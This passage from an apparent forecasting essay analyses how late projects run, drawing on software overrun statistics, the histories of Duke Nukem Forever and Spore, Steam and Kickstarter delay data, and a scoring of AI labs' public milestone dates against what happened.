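Applying the cost figures directly to dates would exaggerate the danger. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also fitted power laws to the smaller sets of projects with effort and schedule data. The last three columns below follow from those fits and apply to a project that is already in the tail at ratio x and is eventually completed.

| Measure | Projects | Tail starts at | Exponent | Chance of at least doubling again | Median final ratio | Mean final ratio |
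|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 2.3 | 41% | 1.7x | 4.3x |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 | 2.6 | 33% | 1.5x | 2.7x |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 3.3 | 20% | 1.35x | 1.8x |

A project that was planned to last 12 months and is still running after 24 has a median total duration of about 32 months and a mean of about 42. It has a one-in-five chance of taking more than 48 months. These delays are long, but much milder than the equivalent cost overruns.

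The tail for schedules starts at a ratio of 1.08, so it covers nearly every project that was noticeably late. Those projects have a median ratio of about 1.46 and a mean of about 1.91. The surveys' average of 1.22 for all projects would fit if about a quarter were in this tail and the rest finished roughly on time. Landmark's average of 2.0 is harder to reconcile. It covers all 106 projects and is still higher than the mean for the late ones here, so a single company's record can evidently differ greatly from the general one.

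### Cancelled and unfinished projects

Nearly all of these figures describe completed projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects because organisations rarely have final figures for them, but expected that including them would make the results worse. The 121 Landmark projects were also all completed. Projects still running when the researchers collected their data are missing too, and those are likely to include some of the slowest.

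In an invented example, a company starts ten projects and plans 12 months for each. Seven finish, after 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 24 months. The company cancels the other three after 20, 30 and 36 months. The finished projects have a mean overrun ratio of 1.29 and a median of 1.17. Nobody can calculate a mean for all ten, because three have no finish date. But those three all ran longer than 18 months, so the median for all ten is midway between 15 and 18 months, a ratio of about 1.4.

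Censoring therefore distorts a median less than a mean, provided that most projects finish and the forecaster knows how many did not. Standard statistical methods for incomplete records usually assume that the cases that drop out would have turned out like the rest. This is doubtful here, because organisations tend to cancel projects with serious problems. It is better to make two forecasts, one for the chance that the project finishes and another for the date if it does.

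### What counts as on time

Some projects meet their deadlines by delivering less. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) describes a project that fell two weeks behind because of a delay to a single system. The customer refused to move the deadline, so the team cut back on testing. It delivered on time, and most surveys would have recorded no schedule overrun.

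Extra work can inflate an overrun. In another project, allowing for functions added after the estimate reduced the measured effort overrun from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. An AI lab could likewise miss a date because it decided to build something more ambitious.

Estimates also differ in whether they include a margin for risk. At one Norwegian software organisation, Grimstad and colleagues found that projects overran estimates of the most likely effort by 11 per cent on average. Where the estimate included a margin for risk, projects used 8 per cent less effort than estimated. Once the researchers removed the margins, both groups had overruns of about 10 per cent. The planners were equally good at estimating, but the raw figures made one group look optimistic and the other cautious. Applying an overrun ratio from one kind of estimate to the other can therefore mislead a forecaster.

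### Old records and new tools

The main data sets are more than ten years old. Age alone is a weak reason to discard them, since Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in cost overruns over the 13 years their data covers, and Jørgensen saw little change since the 1980s. However, few of those projects could have used large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can write code. Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) analyses tasks at a small Ukrainian studio, where the average task took 5.6 hours. Tasks took about half an hour less when the person doing them had access to an LLM.

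Faster work does not by itself reduce the overrun ratio, because planners can shorten their estimates to match. Reducing the working hours a project needs also does not shorten its schedule by the same proportion. Shape of Code describes newly released records of 1,211 projects, in which projects that needed the same number of working hours could differ about tenfold in how many days they took.

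## Duke Nukem Forever, Spore and delays in video games

Most records of software overruns cover business systems, whose schedules few people outside the project saw. Game studios, like AI labs, announce dates publicly, sometimes years ahead. *Duke Nukem Forever* and *Spore* are two of the best-known late games, but their delays differed greatly in length and kind.

### Fourteen years of Duke Nukem Forever

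3D Realms, a studio in Texas, released the shooting game *Duke Nukem 3D* in January 1996 after about a year and a half of work. In a press release on 25 April, 3D Realms (1997) said it expected the sequel "before summer of 1998", about 14 months later. The plan looked plausible because the studio had licensed the Quake II engine, the software that draws a game's world and runs what happens in it, from another developer, id Software, instead of writing its own. But id was still finishing Quake II, and its code did not reach 3D Realms until November 1997, halfway to the deadline.

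By March 1998 the studio had stopped naming a date. *When It's Done* (Siegler, 1998), a post on the company's website, gave its title as the only answer to when the game would come out. In June, just as the original target date was passing, the team switched to a newer engine, Epic Games' Unreal. *Duke Nukem Forever to use Unreal Engine* (Siegler, 1998) relayed a message from project leader George Broussard, who expected only a slight delay and said the game data would convert "without a hitch". Chris Hargrove, a programmer on the team, later said that in many respects the switch meant starting again.

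Progress reports from the following months are hard to reconcile. In August, the level designers were all working on "real" levels (3D Realms, *Duke Nukem Forever Development Update*, 1998). In December, they were about to start on "real" maps, and an "immense amount of work" remained (Siegler, *Duke Nukem Forever Update*, 1998). Either the team had thrown levels away or it had changed what it meant by "real". The next year, the team moved again, to a later version of Unreal, and only about half of the game's weapons existed by then (Siegler, *George Broussard Interview*, 1999).

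Three of the dates given for the game allow a comparison with what happened:

| Date given in | Target | Time allowed | Time taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Before summer 1998 | 14 months | 170 months | About 12 |
| December 2000 | Late 2001 | About 12 months | 126 months | About 10.5 |
| December 2003 | End of 2004 or early 2005 | About 13 months | 90 months | About 7 |

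The finish seemed about a year away on all three occasions, so even after years of work no one knew how much remained. GameSpot's *No Duke Nukem Forever 'til 2005?* reports the two later targets. 3D Realms gave the last one privately to its publisher, Take-Two, whose chief executive then repeated it to investors. The studio was paying for development itself, so it had less reason than most to exaggerate to a publisher, which suggests it believed the date.

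GameSpot also wrote that the studio had never officially announced a release date, although the 1997 press release contains one. Anyone measuring an overrun has to find the original announcement, because people forget early dates or leave them out.

3D Realms laid off the team in May 2009, after spending more than $20 million of its own money and failing to agree on further funding with Take-Two. Nine former employees kept working on the game from home, and another studio, Gearbox, then took over the project. In September 2010, 2K Games, a Take-Two subsidiary, promised to release the game in 2011. The release date slipped once more, from early May to 10 June 2011, and the game received mostly negative reviews.

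The overrun ratio of 12 uses the 1997 press release as the starting point. If work on the game began as early as January 1996, when its predecessor came out, the plan allowed about 29 months and the game took about 184. The ratio would then be roughly 6, though the game would still be 13 years late.

### The restart loop

Scott Miller, who owned 3D Realms with Broussard, wrote in Apogee Entertainment's *The Truth About DNF* (2022) that the team was always understaffed by at least 50 per cent and that he never saw a good development plan. Because progress was slow, new 3D technology kept appearing before the game was ready, and each time the team in effect restarted the project to use it.

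Miller did not work on the game, and PC Gamer's *Former 3D Realms owners clash over Duke Nukem Forever blame* reports that Broussard accused him of trying to look good by making an old friend look bad. But Broussard had already admitted to the restarts. BetaNews' *90's game hero Duke Nukem returns after delay* quotes him saying that the team had switched engines and started over "a couple of times". When a new trailer appeared in 2007, TechPowerUp quoted him calling the current version, which dated from about 2004, "basically a restart". Miller's complaint about staffing also has some support, since only 18 people were working on the game in 2003.

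The restarts followed a cycle. A rival released better technology, which made the half-built game look dated, so the team adopted the new technology and lost part of its work. While the team rebuilt, the technology improved again. Each decision to switch could be sensible on its own. In 1999 Broussard said that Epic's latest code was faster and had better networking, and that passing it up would be "a colossal mistake". Employees joked that they had to stop him from seeing new games, because he would want to add parts of them to his own.

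A simple model shows how much switching engines can delay a game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better engine appears every 18 months and that each switch destroys half of the work done so far. A team making a game that needs 30 months of work has done 18 months' worth when the first new engine arrives, and keeps 9 after switching. By month 36 it has 27 months' worth, and the second switch leaves it with 13.5. It needs another 16.5 months, so it finishes after 52.5 months.

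| Work the game needs | Time to finish | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months or less | As planned | 1.0 |
| 24 months | 33 months | 1.4 |
| 30 months | 52.5 months | 1.75 |
| 35 months | 108 months | 3.1 |
| 36 months or more | Never | None |

The most work the team can ever accumulate is the time between engines divided by the share lost at each switch:

18 ÷ 0.5 = 36 months

A game that needs slightly less than this comes out very late, and one that needs more never comes out. Small differences in project size can therefore produce enormous differences in delay, which is another way to get a fat tail.

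In this model, understaffing and restarts make each other worse. If doubling the team doubled its speed, which is optimistic, the larger team would finish the 35-month game in 17.5 months, before the first new engine appeared. The smaller team takes about six times as long.

Someone has to be able to stop the loop, but 3D Realms financed the game from its earlier successes and could ignore its publishers. When Take-Two offered a $500,000 bonus for a release by 2007, Broussard said the studio did not care about it. Like the students whose honours thesis had no outside deadline, the team was under little pressure to meet its own dates until the money ran out. Gearbox then shipped the game fairly quickly, but this is weak evidence that deadlines help, because most of the work was already done.

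Studios also change engines for reasons unrelated to rivals. *Why The Majority of Kickstarter Games Fail To Ship On Time* (Okeefe, 2019) describes a remake of *System Shock* whose developers switched engines because the first one made it hard to deliver the console versions they had promised. They lost many of the people who had built the original demo. The maker of *Ghost Song* started from scratch after what he called "catastrophic engine failure".

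### Spore's delay and its shrinking scope

*Spore* lets players guide a species from a single cell to a spacefaring civilisation. The designer Will Wright and his studio, Maxis, began work in 2000 and first showed the game publicly at a developers' conference in March 2005. By the usual account, they promised a release within the year at three consecutive E3 trade shows, from 2005 to 2007. That account cannot be quite right about 2007, because by May the publisher, Electronic Arts (EA), was already talking about a release in the first half of 2008.

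Spore's planned release date kept changing. In August 2007 EA's chief executive, John Riccitiello, was aiming for March, April or May 2008, and in October Wright said the game would take about six more months. In January 2008 Riccitiello said only that it would be out before the end-of-year holidays. In February EA announced a date in early September, which it met.

Riccitiello also said that EA had left *Spore* out of its financial guidance because games of that size are hard to predict. EA was more cautious in its forecasts to investors, where a mistake could be costly, than when discussing possible release dates for the game.

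If the 2005 promise meant the end of that year, *Spore* was two years and eight months late. It took about 5 times as long as promised when counted from E3 2005, when the promise allowed only seven or eight months, but about 1.5 times as long when counted from the start of work in 2000. The corresponding figures for *Duke Nukem Forever* are about 12 and 6. Whether *Spore* is an extreme case or ordinary late software therefore depends on the starting date.

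The more useful lesson from *Spore* is that the finished game differed from the 2005 version. In 2005 it had seven phases: cell, underwater, creature, tribe, city, civilisation and space. It shipped with five. Maxis appears to have merged the city phase into the civilisation phase, but it cut the underwater phase altogether. The 2005 demonstration showed a flying creature, while creatures in the finished game could only jump and glide. The animals also changed from fairly realistic to rounder and cuter, which was partly a matter of taste.

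These cuts make the measured delay too small. A bet on when a game called *Spore* would go on sale had a clear answer, but someone who had bet in 2005 on when players would get everything in the demonstration could reasonably say that the day never came. The completion criterion therefore has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a late product is the promised one or a reduced version.

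### How late games usually are

*An Empirical Study of Delayed Games on Steam* (Grewal, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined 23,485 games on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, using data from January 2016 to April 2020. For 19,421 of them, the developer's first stated release date was a specific day. About 48 per cent of those games came out late, by a median of 14 days. Only 1,546, or 8 per cent, were more than three months late.

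These figures make games look very punctual, but developers often post a date on Steam when a game is nearly ready. Grewal and colleagues give no typical lead time for specific days, but they report that developers who named a quarter of a year did so a median of 39 days before it began, and those who named a month did so a median of 7 days before. A quarter is easier to hit because it is three times as long as a month, yet only 44 per cent of developers who named a quarter met it, compared with 69 per cent of those who named a month. Developers who name a quarter are probably further from finishing and less sure of their schedule.

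The sample also omits games that were never released, which hides the worst cases. Other features of the data exaggerate lateness. The researchers dropped games that came out early, because many had used an unrealistic placeholder date. Until August 2019, developers could also change their release dates whenever they liked, and some postponed on purpose to stay on Steam's list of upcoming games.

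On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, developers ask people to pay for a game before most of it is built, and they give an estimated delivery date when they ask. The blogger Un Subject (2014), in *A Look at Kickstarted Video Game Delivery Rates*, tracked 366 game projects funded between 2009 and 2012. By the end of 2013, only 37 per cent had delivered everything they promised and another 8 per cent had delivered part of it. About one in ten was on time, and almost half were at least a year late.

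Some of the missing games were just late. Projects funded at the end of 2012 had only a year to deliver before the count. Of 100 randomly chosen games whose Kickstarter funding closed in 2014, 68 eventually came out, 28 apparently never did, and the outcome of the other four is unclear. These are different projects, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an early count can greatly overstate the share of failures.

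Well-funded projects were late too. Okeefe looked at the 50 Kickstarter games with the most backers and found that nearly 94 per cent of the 47 he could assess had missed their date. The 35 that had come out were about 13 months late on average. When he added the unreleased games and removed the three punctual ones, the average rose to 19 months. About one month of that increase comes from removing the punctual games, and the rest comes from the unfinished projects, whose delays were still growing.

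### Why the stage matters

The same tendency to underestimate can produce a 14-day delay or a one-year delay, depending on how much work is left when a studio sets its release date. Suppose a studio always needs 1.5 times as long as it expects. If it sets the date when it expects 20 more months of work, it will take 30 months and be 10 months late. If it waits to set the date until it expects one more month of work, it will take six weeks and be about 15 days late.

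Waiting to announce a date also keeps failures out of the record. A studio that gives up in its second year will usually have promised a date already if it used Kickstarter, but may never have posted one if it planned to release on Steam. Together these effects could explain much of the gap between the two sites, though the teams also differ. Many Kickstarter creators had never run a project before. A developer on *Ghost Song* told Okeefe that its original date, May 2014, was a guess that matched the deadlines of similar campaigns. The guess in effect relied on a reference class of other people's promises instead of their results.

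Raising more money than planned can also delay a game. WayForward asked for $400,000 on Kickstarter to make *Shantae: Half-Genie Hero* and raised $776,000. It had promised extra features at higher funding levels, so it had to make a much bigger game. By the time it realised this, it could no longer change the delivery date on its Kickstarter page.

*Grand Theft Auto VI* was late by its first announced release date but on time by its last. The date had changed twice, most recently on 6 November 2025, according to GameDropRadar's *Grand Theft Auto VI Release Date*. The new date was 19 November 2026, and Radar Digital's *GTA VI is released worldwide after 13-year wait* (2026) reports that the developer, Rockstar Games, launched the game that day. Rockstar thus kept a date it had set just over a year ahead, which 3D Realms never managed. The 13 years in the headline are the time since the previous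 game in the series, so they do not measure a delay.

### Famous failures as a reference class

People remember *Duke Nukem Forever* because it was so late. Using it to predict the delay of another project is like estimating the height of a stranger from a list of record holders. The earlier figures for IT schedules give a rough idea of how unusual it was. Among IT projects that ran noticeably late, the chance of a ratio above 12 would be

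(12 ÷ 1.08)^−2.3 ≈ 0.004

or about one in 250. Game schedules may have a fatter tail than this. But Steam alone offered more than 45,000 games when Grewal and colleagues wrote, so a few spectacular cases would be unsurprising even if most games came out within weeks of their dates.

Focusing on famous games can also hide failures. If Gearbox had not stepped in after the 2009 layoffs, *Duke Nukem Forever* would be missing from any average of completed games. Most abandoned games get far less attention, as the 28 that vanished from the 2014 Kickstarter sample probably did. A list of famous late games therefore exaggerates how late a finished project is likely to be and gives almost no information about the chance that a project never finishes.

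Steam's median of 14 days would be just as misleading for a distant AI milestone. OpenAI gave its March 2028 date 29 months in advance, with much of the work still to do, so the Kickstarter record is a closer comparison in that respect. But a small team making its first game has little in common with a company that employs thousands of people.

The individual histories are more useful for identifying warning signs. A forecaster can check whether a team has started over, whether anyone outside it can enforce a deadline, and whether the product still matches the original promise. The restart loop occurs only when the standard rises faster than the team can work and each attempt to catch up destroys a large part of what the team has built. If nearly all the work survives a change of technology, the same improvements that kept 3D Realms starting over could help a project finish sooner.

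## What AI labs' stated dates meant and how they turned out

It is harder to tell whether a lab has built a system that can do research than whether the game *Duke Nukem Forever* was on sale. A forecaster who wants to correct a lab's date therefore has to establish what the lab was estimating, and then how its earlier estimates turned out.

### Four kinds of statement

Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, publishes a yearly collection of predictions about AI. The predictions from people who run labs fall into four groups.

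Some of the dates AI labs state are plans for their own projects. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, guessed that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI's plan to build an AI research intern is another example. Other dates are for product releases, such as a new version of the model behind ChatGPT.

A third kind is a forecast about the whole field. Fortune reported in September 2025 that Altman would be very surprised if no model could do things beyond human ability by 2030, while Amodei expected AI to beat people at almost everything by 2027. The last kind is an aspiration, such as the statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that "maybe" AI could help cure all disease within a decade or so.

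Only plans and release dates are clearly project estimates. The people who give them control the staff and computers assigned to the work, and can underestimate how long it will take, as Buehler's students did with their theses. Someone who forecasts the whole field is mostly predicting other people's work, and a rival lab can make the forecast come true. An aspiration may have no schedule behind it.

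Field forecasts also differ in how sure the speaker is that the milestone will arrive by the stated date. Suppose a lab head thinks a milestone has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within one year, 50 per cent within three and 90 per cent within six. She could honestly say that it might come within a year, that it will probably take about three, or that she would be very surprised to wait more than six. If it arrives after three years, those remarks have overrun ratios of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, although all three come from the same forecast.

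Real statements often mix these kinds. The day after OpenAI's livestream, Altman posted a summary, which *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces. He gives the months for the intern and the automated researcher, as a plan would, and then warns, "We may totally fail at this goal."

### AI writing 90 per cent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest. He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it after twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant or what would count as code.

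About seven months later, the AI safety group Redwood Research checked the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which applied it to Anthropic alone. The author considered this a charitable reading. Amodei had just told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before limiting this to "many teams". Drawing partly on private conversations with staff, Redwood Research concluded that AI wrote about 90 per cent of merged code (code added to a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but nearer 50 per cent across the company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50 if it also included scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

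Anthropic's staff also gave varying figures in the following months. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of its coding product Claude Code, put the share of code written by AI across the company at "pretty much 100%". Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that a spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of merged code in May 2026. A footnote explains that the company's leaders had been saying 90 per cent or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's work and because other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. In a hypothetical case where Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, automatic tools 8 and people 10, Claude's share would be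 82 per cent of all lines but 89 per cent (82 ÷ 92) of the lines written by Claude or people.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that, according to the amended filing, Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had cited the same percentage from the original filing a few days earlier. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

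Figures from outside Anthropic are lower. TechSpot puts Google's share at 25 per cent in October 2024, 50 per cent in late 2025 and 75 per cent in spring 2026. Nolan cites a *Science* study that found AI wrote about 29 per cent of American Python functions on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public proposals to change code on GitHub and found a visible mark of an AI agent on 17.8 per cent. This figure undercounts AI's contribution because people can paste in AI-written code without leaving a mark.

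Taking six months as the time allowed, the forecast scores as follows:

| What counts as "the code" | When AI reached 90 per cent | Months taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | By October 2025 | 7 or fewer | 1.2 or less |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Possibly by October 2025 | About 7 | About 1.2 |
| Merged code across Anthropic | Between May and September 2026 | 14 to 18 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
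| Code at Google | Not by spring 2026 | More than 12 | More than 2 |
| Code everywhere | Apparently not by December 2026 | More than 20 | More than 3.3 |

Merged code across Anthropic is the most reasonable of these criteria for comparing the forecast with later figures, because the company has reported something close to it more than once. But Amodei did not limit his forecast to Anthropic. A commenter on Taylor's review also doubted that Redwood Research's reading was charitable, since companies that write a lot of routine code might use AI more heavily than a lab working on something new. Redwood Research suggests that Amodei's middle estimate was about four and a half months, and using that instead of six months raises the ratio for merged code to between 3.1 and 4.0.

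Even if people agree on the share of code that AI writes, that share may not measure what listeners cared about. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, AI writes 90 per cent of the code but the engineers have as much to do as before. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that a 90 per cent share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic later reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Taylor marked Amodei's forecast "False in the relevant sense" because she did not think the number of lines was a relevant measure.

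The miss is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Redwood Research reads the forecast as giving about a 65 per cent chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35 per cent chance of failure. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of failure at 80 per cent. The miss then favours the sceptic by

0.80 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.3 to 1

That is a modest shift. If Amodei had said he was 95 per cent sure, the same miss would have favoured the sceptic by 16 to 1. It is hard to judge how wrong a forecast was when the forecaster gave no probability.

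### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI gave itself about 11 months, until September 2026, to create an automated research intern and reported success after a little over ten, an overrun ratio of about 1.0. Altman had called the September date "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the word he also used for the March 2028 date. OpenAI has therefore met at least one goal on time that it had called only plausible.

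A reporter for The Information had singled out the prediction as "very specific". It named a month, but the milestone was less specific. OpenAI originally described the intern as a system that would meaningfully speed up its researchers, and The Decoder reported it in similar terms. Altman's post added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. These descriptions didn't specify what tasks the intern had to do, how often it had to succeed, or how much help it could have.

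OpenAI filled in some of these details when it announced that it had met the goal. It described an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a fair description of what human interns do, and nothing suggests that OpenAI made the goal easier on purpose. But a company that defines a milestone after seeing its results will naturally choose a definition that fits what it has built.

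The ratio depends on how the original goal is read. If the intern only had to speed up research noticeably, OpenAI may have had one before September, and the ratio would be below 1.0. Under OpenAI's own definition, the ratio is about 1.0. A stricter reader might expect an intern to finish most multi-day tasks without human help. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the ones in its definition, so by the stricter standard the intern was probably still unfinished.

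OpenAI also did not say how often the intern has to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system completes 50 per cent of three-day tasks in September 2026, 80 per cent in March 2027 and 95 per cent in March 2028. Any of these dates could reasonably count as the intern's arrival. The intern would then have taken about 1.0, 1.5 or 2.6 times the 11 months that OpenAI allowed.

### Forecasts that came early and late

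In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of making "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" it would have systems that could make more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond.

Much larger discoveries came in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which tasks computers cannot solve even approximately in a reasonable time (computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

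OpenAI had allowed about 26 months for significant discoveries, counting to the beginning of 2028. The first of these proofs took 11 months, about 0.4 times as long as OpenAI had allowed. OpenAI had given a date by which it was confident of success, so it presumably thought success could come earlier. Even so, moving that date later to correct for the planning fallacy would have made the forecast worse.

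Another forecast from inside a lab came true slightly early. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Anthropic reports that by about March 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take people 12 hours. This figure comes from METR's tests and is for tasks that the model completes half the time. Schrittwieser's prediction, as Taylor quotes it, doesn't specify a success rate, and the date would be later if near-perfect reliability were required.

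Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, wrote in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". At the end of 2025, Taylor judged this prediction mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to score. Musk had already moved the date by then, saying in 2025 that an AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure".

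Musk's date stayed about a year away, much as 3D Realms' did. His second statement sets a much harder test than his first, because a system could be smarter than any person overall and still be worse than a child at some tasks. By December 2026 AI had proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, so someone could argue that the first statement came true about a year late. Because Musk never said how to compare an AI with a person, no one can calculate a reliable ratio for his forecast.

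### GPT-5 and the superalignment team

An AI lab can move a model's name from one system to another, which complicates scoring release dates, even though they ought to be easier to score than forecasts about intelligence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had spent more than 18 months developing GPT-5 under the code name Orion, and that Microsoft, its largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024. In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. He said GPT-5 would be a different system, combining the company's ordinary models with those that reason at length before they answer, and would arrive in "months".

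In April 2025 Altman postponed GPT-5 by "a few months". He said that OpenAI could make the model much better than it had first thought, and that fitting everything together had been harder than expected. OpenAI also decided to release o3, a reasoning model, separately, after saying in February that it would not. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025.

GPT-5 was released almost six months after the February announcement. If "months" meant about three, the overrun ratio is 2.0, and if it meant anything up to six, GPT-5 was on time. If work on Orion began around the middle of 2023 and was meant to finish a year later, as Microsoft expected, its release as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 gives a ratio of about 1.7. Microsoft's expectation was not a public promise, though, so Orion is better evidence about how AI projects run than about how labs choose the dates they announce.

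Under its superalignment plan of July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It assigned a new team to the work and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. OpenAI called the goal extremely ambitious and did not guarantee success, so the plan was partly an aspiration, but it had staff, a budget and a deadline.

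OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months into the planned 48, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Like a cancelled software project, the case has no overrun ratio. The goal itself is harder to classify. Other OpenAI staff have continued to work on alignment, and the July 2027 deadline has not passed, but in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to fully automate its own improvement while keeping the resulting systems aligned. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

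Part of the plan has reappeared with a different date. OpenAI now says that an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, could also do alignment research. The 2023 project could be scored as continuing under another name or, more strictly, as abandoned.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast about the whole field. If "early 2027" means the first three months of the year, Anthropic allowed about 24 months, and 21 have passed.

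Anthropic said powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and interact with the physical world.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves little doubt about the first ability in mathematics, but Anthropic said it would cover most disciplines. People also disagree about what it means to match a Nobel Prize winner. A commenter on Taylor's review pointed out that prize-winning discoveries take years, whereas Anthropic was describing work that lasts weeks at most. On that reading, a system could be as capable as a prize winner on every task it attempts and still never make a prize-winning discovery.

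Progress on long tasks is easier to measure. According to Anthropic, METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tests could measure. The length of task that models can manage had been doubling about every four months. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, that trend gives

16 × 2^(8/4) = 64 hours

by December, or eight working days. A task of four 40-hour weeks would be 160 hours, which the same trend reaches in about May 2027. So if "weeks" means about a month of work, the trend points a couple of months past Anthropic's window. It would reach two weeks, or 80 hours, by about January 2027.

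Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a clearer weakness in choosing goals, where Claude still had large gaps in both engineering and research. Anthropic also compared Claude Mythos Preview's suggestions with researchers' own choices at 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a detour. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion in 64 per cent of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. By September, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, according to the headline of Campbell (2026).

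There is less evidence about the physical world. 金融界 reports that Anthropic's researchers, with Claude's help, worked out the structure of a large protein particle and shortened its purification from about three days to 90 minutes. Claude was assisting people in a laboratory, and it is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether that is enough.

The forecast has not yet proved right or wrong. Some of the four abilities have partly arrived, so a lenient judge may declare success by March 2027 and a strict one much later. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if powerful AI did not arrive in time. Naming an outside judge in advance would have removed that worry.

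### The cases compared

The times in the table below run from the date of the statement to the date the milestone was reached. Where the speaker gave a range, the deadline is its later end.

| Statement | Kind | Said | Deadline | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code, taken as merged code at Anthropic | Field forecast | March 2025 | September 2025 | Reached between May and September 2026 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
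| OpenAI's research intern | Own deliverable | October 2025 | September 2026 | Reached September 2026 | About 1.0 |
| AI makes more significant discoveries | Field forecast | November 2025 | Start of 2028 | Reached October 2026 | About 0.4 |
| OpenAI's superalignment plan | Own deliverable and aspiration | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team dissolved May 2024 | None |
| AI smarter than any single human | Field forecast | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed | Above 1.0 |
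| GPT-5 | Product release | February 2025 | "Months" | Released August 2025 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Anthropic's powerful AI | Field forecast | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Undecided | None yet |

The largest misses, in both directions, were forecasts about the field. The three statements about OpenAI's own work are the most like ordinary software estimates. Of the three plans, one was completed on time, one was on time or somewhat late, and one was abandoned. Averaging the ratios in the last column would be a mistake because it would mix different kinds of statement and leave out the abandoned plan.

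### Why the cases are not a fair sample

These well-known statements may not be representative, because people remember predictions that were bold or embarrassingly wrong. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that Taylor scored in her review, eight overestimated what AI would do by the deadline, one (her own) underestimated it, and two were correct or partly correct. But her review has a similar problem. She calls her collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. Only two of the 11 predictions, Musk's and Amodei's, came from people who run AI labs.

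Scoring predictions as true or false also hides how late they were. One forecaster in Taylor's list, Aidan McLau, gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The prediction was false, but less than 11 months after its deadline, Claude helped to solve one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who cared when AI would reach that level, but not which company's model would do it, would call this a short delay.

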